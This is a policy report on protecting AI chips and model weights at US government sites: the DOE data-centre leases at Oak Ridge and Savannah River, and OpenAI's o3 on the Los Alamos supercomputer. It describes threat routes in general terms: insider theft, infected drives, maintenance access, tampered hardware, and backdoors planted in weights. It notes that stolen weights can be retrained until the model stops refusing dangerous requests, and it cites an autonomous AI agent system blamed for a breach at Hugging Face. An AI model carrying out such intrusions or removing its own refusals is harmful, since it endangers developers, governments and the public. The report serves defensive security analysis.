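# Security of AI Chips and Model Weights at Government-Hosted Computing Sites

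## What these sites hold and who might want it

Governments have begun to host advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on their own property, mainly in two ways. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, the government runs a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on a government supercomputer. At other nuclear sites, some working and some closed, the US Department of Energy (DOE) plans to lease land to companies that will build their own data centres. Both arrangements put valuable computing chips and the files that hold AI models on public land. Securing such a site means stopping anyone from stealing, altering or wrecking the chips or the files.

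### Weights, chips and checkpoints

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Each weight sets how strongly one step of a calculation affects the next, and before training the weights are more or less random. During training, a program repeatedly shows the model some text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After training on trillions of words, the model can write software or explain a contract. The file that contains the trained weights is, for practical purposes, the model. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without asking the developer, or train it further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests. They also need some code and a description of how the weights fit together, but these are small, and much of the design is common knowledge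 in the field.

AI chips do the arithmetic, carrying out enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Many of them are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market that Nvidia dominates, while Google designs its own chip, the TPU. Frontier training, which means training a model at or near the most capable level of its time, uses tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. At that scale some of the hardware is always failing, so engineers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one after a crash. Checkpoints make security harder because they add more files to guard, and one from late in a run may be nearly as good as the finished model.

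To find the size of a weights file, multiply the number of parameters by the bytes that each one takes up. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (a round figure, since the leading American companies seldom publish theirs) and stores each in a common 16-bit format, which takes 2 bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes.

A pocket-sized drive can hold that much. Rounding each number to half a byte shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. A full training checkpoint is larger because it also stores the running averages that the training program needs to resume. One common training setup takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for the same model, which still fits on a single large hard drive.

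Producing a model's weights file costs far more than copying it. The developer pays for chips, electricity, data, researchers and failed experiments, and for the largest models the total is hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A thief only has to pay for a drive to hold the copy. Copying also leaves the original in place, so there is no missing file to alert the owner.

### Who controls what

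The two hosting arrangements divide control differently, and most questions about protection turn on that division.

| | Government-run machine | Private data centre on leased public land |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | The government owns both | The government owns the land; a company builds and runs the data centre |
| Network | The government decides what connects to the machine, and can cut it off from the internet | The company decides, and normally needs outside connections to serve its customers |
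| Staff | Government employees and the contractor that runs the laboratory, many with security clearances | The company's employees and suppliers, with clearances only if the lease or a contract demands them |
| Weights | The developer owns the model, and the government holds a copy | The company holds them, or its customers do |

When a developer puts its weights on a government machine, it gives up physical control of one copy of its most valuable file. It has to trust the host laboratory's guards, network security and personnel checks, which at a weapons laboratory are stricter than most companies could manage. The government also takes on a risk because it relies on a model it did not train.

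When the government leases land for a data centre, it is the landlord. It can write conditions into the lease, and the law may give it other powers, but the company hires the staff, buys the equipment and chooses the network. Guards at a nuclear site are there to protect the nuclear material, and whether they also protect a tenant's servers depends on what the parties have agreed. Several companies may also share the data centre. One firm can own it and rent the machines to a second, which runs models for a third, so the weights most worth stealing may belong to a company that is not a party to the lease.

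### Four kinds of harm

Theft of weights gets the most attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, finds that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are more capable on average than open-weight models, whose developers publish them. It says the risks from a stolen closed model would resemble those from a published model, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". A developer that serves a model from its own machines can watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody does this when a thief runs a stolen copy. A rival state that stole the weights would get a leading model without spending the years and money to develop one, and could use it for military or intelligence work.

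Theft of chips or chip designs is a national security concern because computing power limits what AI a country can train. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China for that reason, though the Trump administration has recently moved to ease the rules. Stealing chips from a guarded building would be a slow way around the restrictions because frontier training needs so many, and smuggling diverted shipments is presumably easier. Designs are more exposed because they are files, which can be copied as easily as weights. But a design is worth less on its own, since the thief still needs a factory able to make the chip. Secrets about AI computing have been stolen from American companies before. According to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*, a former CIA officer told senators that a Google engineer stole such secrets for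 China and used them to build a company.

Tampering is harder to spot than theft and, at a weapons laboratory, arguably worse. An attacker with access to the weights could train in a hidden flaw that appears only in response to a particular phrase or situation. Altering a chip or its low-level software could make it leak data or spoil calculations. In either case, the scientists using the machine would keep trusting it. One good check for altered weights is a short digital fingerprint of the weights file, which the developer computes and anyone can later use to confirm that the file hasn't changed. This check can't detect an attack that corrupted the training data before the fingerprint was made.

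Sabotage means disabling the computing, whether by cutting the power or cooling, damaging the machines, or erasing the checkpoints. It becomes a national security matter to the extent that a government depends on the site, and an attacker would presumably strike when that dependence was greatest. Precautions against sabotage and theft can also conflict. Storing extra copies of the weights elsewhere protects a developer from sabotage but gives a thief more places to steal them from.

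In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets, the gravest forms of these harms, scored highest for importance. The paper drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper warns that some of its recommendations, such as auditing and red-teaming (hiring friendly attackers to probe a system), could enlarge that market. Deterrence is not among the examples it gives, and it is hard to see how a firm would sell it.

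### The attackers

Criminals currently seem to make more money from the use of AI than from model weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) summarises findings from Google's security teams on "LLMjacking", in which hackers steal the digital keys to an organisation's AI service and resell the access, leaving the organisation with the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million for some victims before the access was cut off. Thieves can therefore steal computing time without touching a chip or a weights file, and an operator at a government-hosted site has to guard against them as well as against spies.

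Rival firms want to catch up, and they can try to do so without a break-in by questioning a competitor's model in bulk and training their own on the answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese companies of doing this, "likely with Chinese government awareness". As that phrase suggests, it can be hard to separate a rival firm from a rival state.

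Insiders are people who misuse their legitimate access to a site, a system or a supply chain, either by choice or because someone forces them to. They may be acting for themselves or for any of the other attackers. American prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with planting a bug in an executive conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that the recorder was allegedly inside toilet paper behind a television. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, gives the trial date as 20 January. The alleged target was conversation about the company's technology, not model weights. If the charge is true, the bugging involved no hacking, so a firewall would not have prevented it.

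States are the most patient and best-resourced attackers. RAND, an American research institute, puts the best-resourced state operations at the top of its five grades of attacker. On 21 July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the attacks of September 2001, and much of it concerned spying on AI companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the committee that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. In his view, counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies, had to start from the question of "who holds the keys right now", and the government was no longer the only one holding them.

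H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because, after 2001, counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers inside American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that the targets had widened to include private companies. He also criticised the easing of controls on chip exports to China and wanted much tougher action against smuggling. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that many individual states are poorly equipped to track and respond to Chinese spying. Defense One points out that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it ordered for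 quantum computing.

All four witnesses had held government posts close to the subject, in administrations of both parties, but in public they offered only their judgement. The precedents in Defense One's account are thefts of data on military aircraft and the accusations about copying models through their answers, with no case of a spy stealing weights. The hearing is good evidence that experienced people expect attempts to steal weights, but much weaker evidence about how often such attempts succeed.

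### Has anyone stolen weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It noted, however, that some developers had promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders while others had made no public commitment, and that research suggested AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. One would also expect a competent theft to leave no public record, because the original file stays in place, the thief has every reason to keep quiet, and a victim who discovers the theft may prefer not to disclose it.

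A year later the statement needs amending, because Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. In the first, which it discovered on 6 October, attackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, on 23 and 24 October, they broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines and ran their own program on those machines. On 9 November the company confirmed that for a limited set of accounts the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese trade site DoNews, specifically lists unfinished model weights among the data the intruders reached. Press reports differ on which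 intrusion exposed the AI data.

If the intruders copied what they reached, this is a theft of model weights that the victim has acknowledged, and the sentence from 2025 no longer holds as written. The case is still modest, because the weights were unfinished and belonged to a few customers. They may also have been adapted versions of models that anyone can download, since part of Fireworks' business is serving open-weight models. Greig describes the group behind the first intrusion as well known and financially motivated, which fits criminals looking for keys to resell better than it fits a plan to acquire a model. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of finished weights from a leading developer. The attackers in the second intrusion got in through the company that rented out the machines, a route that is relevant to any site with several companies in one building.

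Two other incidents in 2026 were somewhat similar. In July, intruders broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, and reached internal datasets and several credentials. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) attributes the whole operation to an autonomous AI agent system, so small attackers may increasingly be able to do work that once required a large group. The company checked its public models for tampering and found no evidence of it.

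The other incident, in April, involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the general public. A handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to it on the day it was announced. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group used the model regularly, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Anthropic told Euronews (2026) that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that the activity extended beyond the outside vendor's environment. The model ran on machines the group did not control, so Anthropic could in principle cut off access, but it could not have taken back a copy of the weights.

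## The Oak Ridge and Savannah River leases

DOE began looking for companies to build AI data centres on its land in 2025. It set out detailed terms for two plots at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a site that dates from the wartime atomic bomb project and now houses a large science laboratory. DOE has since turned down the bids it received there, so no company has to follow those terms, but they still show how much protection the department thought to ask of a private tenant. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which does nuclear weapons work, DOE has chosen a company to negotiate with.

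### A security duty that lasted six months

The plan to put AI data centres on federal land is older than the present administration. On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Departments of Defense and Energy to each find at least three sites that they could lease to private companies for "frontier AI data centers", meaning ones that could produce a model roughly as good as the best of its time. The target was to have them running by the end of 2027.

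The order listed ten characteristics that the departments should look for in a site, such as stable ground, nearby transmission lines and good telecommunications. None was about how easy the site would be to guard. The tenth mentioned national security, but it was meant to keep a data centre from interfering with other security work.

Contracts were to protect the computing itself. Biden's order defined "lab-security measures" as steps against physical, cyber or other threats that could disrupt a data centre's operation, compromise the integrity of what it stores or allow unauthorised access. The order also defined "model weight". The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, listed stronger lab security among the obligations that the two departments would put on developers, along with paying the full cost of construction and buying clean power.

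President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and issued Executive Order 14318, which aims to speed up permits for data centres. According to the National Law Review, the White House complained in a fact sheet that Biden's order had burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The complaint was not about security, but the revocation also ended DOE's duty to include security terms in its leases. DOE could still include them, since its power to lease land comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and not from either president's order.

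### Sixteen sites, then four

By then DOE was already running its own programme. In April 2025 it named 16 candidate sites, ranging from civilian science laboratories to the Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons (*DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, Department of Energy, 2025). DOE invited comments from companies and the public in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025). It advertised "secure locations" as one advantage of its land and asked what problems respondents foresaw with physical security and cybersecurity. Its description of a possible lease mentioned costs and electricity rules but no security terms. DOE hoped construction would start by the end of 2025.

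The answers that arrived in May were divided. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wanted DOE to prioritise security when choosing sites. *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (CNAS, 2025) predicts that data centres which train and host powerful AI will become prime targets for theft and sabotage, and describes federal land as an unusual opportunity to protect them. CNAS recommended controls that "go beyond baseline compliance with commercial standards". It also suggested that DOE ask for ideas on how to resist sophisticated attackers, and that tenants and DOE do research together.

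RAND researchers also replied to DOE, in *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025), which covers siting, power and the category of DOE's questions that included security. RAND's later study, *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026), rated 17 DOE sites on whether they could power a large AI data centre. Pantex and the Kansas City National Security Campus rated highest, and both are weapons sites that DOE had not chosen.

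Developers mostly asked for speed. The Data Center Coalition's *DCC Comments on the Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) opens with six things the industry wanted DOE to settle before anyone could bid, including power, permits and the length of the lease, but not protection against theft or sabotage. The coalition asked for 99-year leases to give developers "long-term stability and security", by which it meant security of tenure. It also wanted DOE to model its terms on land agreements that had already worked commercially.

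Some of the coalition's figures help explain why its members might be wary of unusual security rules. A data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, and customers' contracts require it to be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. If a safeguard cut the network whenever it detected something suspicious, a single false alarm could use up those five minutes. Owners also replace computing equipment every three to five years, so a 99-year lease would span about 20 or more generations of equipment, and any security terms fixed at the start would soon be out of date.

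There is a good argument for ordinary commercial standards. Companies know how to meet them and lenders know what they cost. A data centre developer who finds DOE's terms too burdensome can go abroad or build on private land, where DOE has no say. CNAS was worried about that too, so it wanted fast, predictable environmental reviews. But the company running a data centre bears only part of the loss if somebody steals the weights. The rest falls on the model's developer, who may be only a customer, and on the public if a hostile state gets the model. Standards designed around ordinary business losses are likely to leave out the public's share.

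On 24 July 2025 DOE picked Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Savannah River and the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, as sites for AI data centers and energy infrastructure (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, Department of Energy, 2025). Idaho invited applications on 9 September, and Oak Ridge and Savannah River did so on 30 September.

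### The land at Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offered two areas. Site Area A is about 95 acres beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory, home of the Frontier supercomputer. Site Area B is up to 150 acres a few miles away, where the huge K-25 building once enriched uranium.

According to DOE, both areas had "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions" in 2025. The first lies outside the laboratory's fence, and a state highway runs through it. A tenant would still be responsible for security, but would start with open ground and could not count on an existing perimeter.

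Site Area B would be harder to close off. The tenant would share roads with neighbouring businesses, and a museum and viewing platform next door receive visitors every day. About 83 of the acres have historic protection. DOE therefore presumed that any data centre there would have to convey the scale of the former K-25 building and "be constructed to draw attention", whereas a security adviser would probably recommend an inconspicuous design.

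DOE also hoped to use some of the computing. It wanted proposals that might help meet the laboratory's own needs from October 2028, and it let bidders discuss offering machine time to its researchers. Government work could then run on a private company's machines, outside the laboratory's fence.

### Checks on foreign ownership

The most detailed security terms in the request cover who can be a tenant. A bidder must be an American organisation under majority American ownership and control, and is subject to three further checks.

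The first (section 3.4.1) keeps out any "Entity of Concern", a category from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The category covers companies on several government lists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms on it. The Secretary of Energy, in coordination with DOE's intelligence office, can add others that pose an unmanageable threat of harming national security or stealing American intellectual property. The law mainly stops these entities from receiving DOE money, but a tenant pays DOE, so DOE required each bidder to certify that neither it nor any other project participant was an Entity of Concern.

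Section 3.4.2 requires the bidder and every participant to disclose their foreign connections. National laboratories and government bodies are exempt, and universities file a shorter form. For the life of the lease, the company must update the disclosure within 15 business days of learning of a change, such as a change in a partner's ownership.

Under section 3.4.3, DOE then reviews each proposal for "undue foreign influence", separately from its technical merit, and keeps monitoring the project afterwards. It can reject the bid, end the lease, or demand that a particular person or company leave the project, and the bidder can't appeal.

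These checks are strict, and few private landlords could carry them out. They would make it difficult for a Chinese state company to become DOE's tenant through a chain of subsidiaries. They would do much less to stop a spy on an American company's staff or a hacker working remotely. Google, for example, would presumably have passed all three checks, but one of its engineers took AI secrets from it for China.

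### Is there a duty to protect chips or weights?

Every bidder must submit a Security Plan covering "cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks", which DOE expects to refine with the winner. The final plan should suit both the tenant's activities and the needs of the site, "based on existing standards". DOE does not name the standards, although the federal government publishes technical guidance. DOE can review security throughout the lease, have the plan amended, and end the lease if a serious risk remains. The power to amend is important because the equipment changes every few years.

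Other parts of the request bear on the computing less directly:

| Subject | What DOE asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | The tenant pays for a fence or boundary marking if the government thinks one necessary | Guards, cameras and access to the server halls |
| Government entry | DOE may enter at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency | Whether someone must escort visitors near the machines |
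| Subleases | DOE must approve them in writing | Whether renting out computing, as opposed to space, counts |
| Users | Bidders should describe who will use the data centre | Whether the foreign checks extend to those users |
| Incidents | The final lease will define what the tenant must report | Whether the tenant must report a theft of weights or chips |

No clause in the request mentions model weights, and chips come up only in a passage about delivering power to them efficiently. DOE does not ask for encryption of stored weights, limits on how much data can leave the network, background checks on the tenant's staff or an inventory of chips. A bidder could offer all of these in its Security Plan, and DOE could insist on them in negotiations, but a company reading the request would not learn that DOE expected any of them.

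Bidders also had little reason to pay for a Security Plan that was much better than acceptable, because an outstanding one would have done little to win the lease. DOE ranked bids on five factors. The most important were the return to the government, which chiefly means rent, and the bidder's finances. Experience came next. The project description and the project plan tied for last, and the Security Plan is one of 17 items in the project plan. Poor security could still disqualify a bid, because DOE reserved the right to exclude anyone whose proposal carried an unacceptable risk on any factor. DOE also said that its assessment of experience would consider whether a bidder understood the site's security requirements and was willing to comply with them.

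Appendix C comes closest to protecting the hardware. It contains clauses that DOE might put in the final lease, depending on the negotiations. One would require the tenant to notify DOE before making certain changes to its equipment, including connecting equipment from a "foreign country of concern" (usually China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) to the internet, using equipment whose code was written in such a country, and giving a company from one physical or remote access after delivery. For example, the tenant would have to notify DOE before letting a Chinese supplier log in to maintain the cooling system, which is a realistic way into a data centre. The clause only requires notice, and the equipment is not banned unless DOE decides to act.

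The same clause covers new deals to license or sell technology to a country of concern, if the technology is in the same area as the project. This might catch a tenant that sold a model to a Chinese company, but it would not help detect a theft, because a thief would not give notice.

The last appendix is labelled a draft lease for Site Area A, but in the published request it contains only a title and a sentence about its purpose. DOE kept the right to add requirements, so the actual lease could have been much stricter than the request, but negotiations never reached that stage.

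### Savannah River, and the move to Ohio and Kentucky

Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (August 2026) that DOE had received proposals for the Oak Ridge land but was turning them down for now. A DOE spokesman said the department would concentrate on completing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio, another former enrichment site. Portsmouth had been among the original 16 sites but not the four. The spokesman did not rule out data centres at Oak Ridge later, and the only reason he gave for the change was where DOE wanted to put its resources. Nothing in his account suggests that security played a part. Earlier that month, DOE had been promoting Oak Ridge as the next "American Energy Hub" in *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026).

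Savannah River belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the DOE agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA (2025) offered ten tracts there totalling 3,103 acres. It said it would judge proposals on technological readiness, finances and plans for obtaining permits, but did not list security.

On 20 July 2026 it chose Amentum, an American engineering contractor that works extensively for the government. NNSA (2026) describes a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of power generation on the site, from natural gas at first and nuclear reactors later. For a sense of scale, suppose that each AI chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking:

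1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts per chip = 500,000 chips.

That is easily enough for frontier training, and the site would almost certainly have met the definition of a frontier AI data centre in Biden's order.

Amentum has won the right to negotiate a lease but does not yet have one. Any agreement still depends on permits, federal approvals and "safety and security evaluations". NNSA did not explain whether those evaluations would cover the danger that a large private building site poses to nearby nuclear work, the protection of the chips and weights, or both. NNSA also did not name the company that would use the computing. Amentum does not develop frontier models, so the weights will probably belong to another company, whose security will matter at least as much as Amentum's.

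Local concern in the Savannah River basin has been about water rather than security. Van Brimmer (2026), in *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*, counts 12 data centre projects planned there.

In Kentucky, too, the publicity has been about money and jobs. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) promises about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at Paducah, and *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) emphasizes the size of the investment. The construction jobs also create a security risk, because thousands of people will pass through the buildings before the first server arrives, and any of them could plant a device. It is not yet clear whether the Paducah and Portsmouth leases will address this risk, or require more than the Oak Ridge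 request did.

Other government landlords are following DOE. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* that the Army has opened land on nine bases to private data centres. The condition that made headlines was that a developer must be able to power the base for 14 days if the public grid fails.

### What a nuclear site's guards do for a tenant

A data centre at Oak Ridge would have received very little of the nuclear site's protection. The lease was for land only, with no utilities "or other services from the Government" unless the parties negotiated them, and guarding is presumably such a service. Some of the land beside Site Area A is restricted and has patrol roads, so a passing guard might notice an intruder. But the request did not oblige the guards to respond to an alarm in the tenant's building or to know what was inside it.

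Most of the request's language about site security is meant to protect DOE from the tenant. It prohibits structures and activities that would "adversely affect site security" and bars the tenant from materially interfering with DOE's work. This is reasonable, because DOE's rules for guarding nuclear sites set the level of protection by how dangerous the nuclear material is, and a data centre has none. But a tenant could comply fully with these clauses and still have weak protection for its own machines.

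DOE could instead offer land inside a fence, where guards would check people and vehicles at the gate. These checks would make it harder to carry off chips or break into the building. They would also delay the tenant's technicians and its frequent server deliveries, and DOE would have to admit many outsiders to a site it built to keep them out. Both DOE and the tenant therefore have reasons to prefer the open land by the highway.

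Even the best fence would not protect the network. A commercial data centre has to connect to its customers, and DOE advertised fast fibre-optic links as one of Oak Ridge's strengths. The Fireworks intruders got in with internal credentials and through a cloud provider's systems, so guards could not have stopped them. An employee with a valid pass could also enter the site and copy weights.

DOE's counterintelligence work may be more useful to a tenant than the department's guards. DOE can investigate a company's owners and suppliers throughout the lease and share what it finds with other agencies. At Oak Ridge, however, those checks covered the bidder and its project partners, and the request was unclear on whether a customer would count as a partner. DOE could settle this in the leases it is now negotiating by applying the same checks to every company that keeps model weights at the site.

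## OpenAI's model weights at Los Alamos

DOE owns the computer at Los Alamos, whereas at Savannah River it would only be the landlord. In May 2025 OpenAI delivered a copy of o3, then its most capable reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering), to Venado, a supercomputer there. By late August, Venado was running o3 on a classified network for scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories.

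### The agreement and the briefcases

The two sides announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado for researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Most of the uses it listed were civilian, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. It also agreed to support work on nuclear security, with "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from OpenAI researchers who held security clearances. OpenAI did not mention that Venado would move to a classified network, which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) disclosed the same day.

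Venado is small by the standards of commercial AI. It has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, each of which joins a general-purpose processor to a GPU, while the data centre planned for Savannah River might hold 500,000 AI chips. Venado could not do frontier training in any reasonable time, but running a finished model takes far less. OpenAI hasn't published the size of o3, so take the 2-terabyte model from earlier and assume that each superchip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory:

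2,000 gigabytes ÷ 96 gigabytes per superchip ≈ 21 superchips.

A running model needs some memory beyond what its weights take up, but Venado would still have room for dozens of copies. The laboratory probably runs several at once to serve many scientists, in which case the weights are in many parts of the machine as well as in a file on disk.

An OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the model weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to a passage from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. This is a sensible way to move such a file, because a courier can account for the drives the whole way, whereas a download passes through equipment that belongs to other people. If OpenAI also encrypted the drives and sent the key separately,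 a thief who stole a briefcase could not have used the weights.

It is less clear what kind of network the weights went onto. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". Vox dates the move to August, after Venado had been used for more general scientific work. If Vox is right, the weights may have spent up to three months on Venado while it had more outside connections than it has now.

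The laboratory said it would use Venado to work on problems such as how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. Vox's reporter, who visited in January 2026, also heard about possibly designing a high explosive that would not go off if dropped. Gary Grider, who works on the laboratory's supercomputers, said demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". In a later headline marking one year of the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced increased use of "super intelligence models on Venado".

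The plural "models" makes it unclear whether o3 is the only one there. NNSA (2025) also used the plural in its version of the August announcement, referring to OpenAI's "latest o-series reasoning models" where the laboratory named o3. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier, so o3 was no longer its best model.

### How a classified network works

A classified network has no connection to the internet, unlike an office network, which normally connects through a firewall meant to let in only legitimate traffic. The classified network has its own cables, switches and terminals, in rooms that only people with the right clearance may enter. Users also need a work-related reason to see a particular set of data.

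A classified network can stretch across a country, although the common term "air-gapped" suggests a single computer in a locked room. Equipment encrypts the traffic before it leaves a guarded site, so anyone who taps the cable gets only scrambled data. Venado's network presumably works this way, because scientists at Livermore, in California, share the machine. An intruder might therefore start from a terminal at any of the three laboratories.

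Files still have to get in and out. Staff scan software for malicious code before bringing it in on a drive or disc, and someone must review material before it leaves. Some networks also use data diodes, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction.

Disconnecting Venado from the internet prevents the easiest attacks. A hacker abroad can't log in even with a valid password, because there is no login page to reach. The first group of intruders at Fireworks AI, who used the company's own credentials, would have had nowhere to enter them. An employee also can't upload the weights in bulk to a private cloud account, because Venado has no connection to it.

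A breach in November 2026 fits this account. Carter (2026), in *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems*, reports that intruders got into a network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to gather publicly available information. No classified material leaked, as one would expect if the agencies keep their classified systems separate. This is weak evidence, though, because the intruders may never have tried to reach those systems.

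Several other dangers remain:

- **Staff.** A cleared scientist or system administrator is already on the right side of the gap. To steal the weights, this person would have to carry them out of the building, which is riskier than uploading them.
- **Removable media.** A network with no internet connection needs drives and discs to bring in software, so it can't ban them altogether. In 2008 an infected flash drive in a laptop at a base in the Middle East led to a serious compromise of American military networks, including classified ones, as William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed two years later.
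- **Maintenance.** Machines break down, and the people who repair them may bring their own parts and diagnostic software.
- **Hardware.** Chips and circuit boards pass through many hands before they reach Los Alamos. Disconnecting the machine can't undo an alteration that someone made at a factory. It does make it much harder for the altered part to send data out, but the part could still spoil calculations or stop working on a chosen date.

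An attacker needs a person or an object inside to breach a disconnected network. This will deter most criminals looking for quick money, but it may not deter a foreign intelligence service, since recruiting people is a large part of its work.

### One machine, two sets of secrets

OpenAI owns the weights on Venado, and the government owns the weapons data. Much of that data is Restricted Data, a legal category of information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials that is classified from the moment someone creates it. OpenAI engineers can't see it without the right clearance. The laboratory's staff had no access to the weights of OpenAI's best models before the company delivered them.

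Vox writes that the chatbot "now has access to" some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data. Using the model does not add this data to its weights. The model processes what scientists type and any files the laboratory connects to it, and the records of those exchanges are kept in separate files. Someone who stole only the original weights would therefore get OpenAI's proprietary technology but no secret government data.

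This would change if the laboratory trained the model further on weapons data, which it has good scientific reasons to do. The adapted model might then reproduce parts of that data in response to certain prompts, and a single file would contain both secrets. OpenAI could no longer take the file back to its offices, even though most of its contents came from OpenAI. The announcements do not mention any such training.

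Model weights also lose their value faster than warhead designs, which can stay dangerous for decades. A set of weights loses much of its value when a better model comes out, so o3 was a far more valuable target in May 2025 than it is now. If OpenAI never replaced o3, the laboratory would soon hold weights that few states would take risks to steal, but each new delivery restores the target's value.

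OpenAI benefits from guards, clearances and inspections that exist to protect the weapons data, though it may not benefit from all of them equally. A reviewer who checks outgoing files for nuclear secrets will find none in a file of ordinary weights, and would need separate instructions to stop it. A file of several terabytes would presumably attract attention anyway, but OpenAI would be unwise to rely on that.

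Other companies provide computing to nuclear weapons organizations under arrangements that divide control differently. Sandia set up its own instance of ChatGPT in Microsoft's cloud in May 2024, and Sandia Lab News describes it as a tool for sensitive but unclassified questions. A laboratory that uses a cloud service doesn't need to hold the model weights. In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data that it set up with Amazon Web Services, which extends cloud computing to weapons data (NNSA 2026).

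### Who can inspect, update or withdraw the model?

OpenAI, the laboratory and NNSA do not answer this question in their announcements. Some terms may be in a contract, and there could be good reasons to keep the details of a classified machine private. But how the machine works limits what each side can do.

To inspect the weights, the laboratory can test how the model behaves and, if OpenAI supplied a cryptographic hash of the file, confirm that nobody altered them in transit. It would struggle to rule out a flaw that predates the transfer, because people can learn little from reading the weights and OpenAI holds the training records. OpenAI would want to know how many copies of the weights exist and who has opened them, but only its employees with security clearances could check on site. Unless the weights stay encrypted even while the chips are using them, Venado's administrators can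 presumably read them. Those administrators may work for Triad National Security, the contractor that manages the laboratory, in which case OpenAI has to trust that company too.

OpenAI may be unable to monitor Venado for misuse as it can its own machines, because users' questions may be classified. The "review of use cases" that OpenAI promised sounds more like approving projects than reading individual questions, and a scientist with an approved project could still ask about something else.

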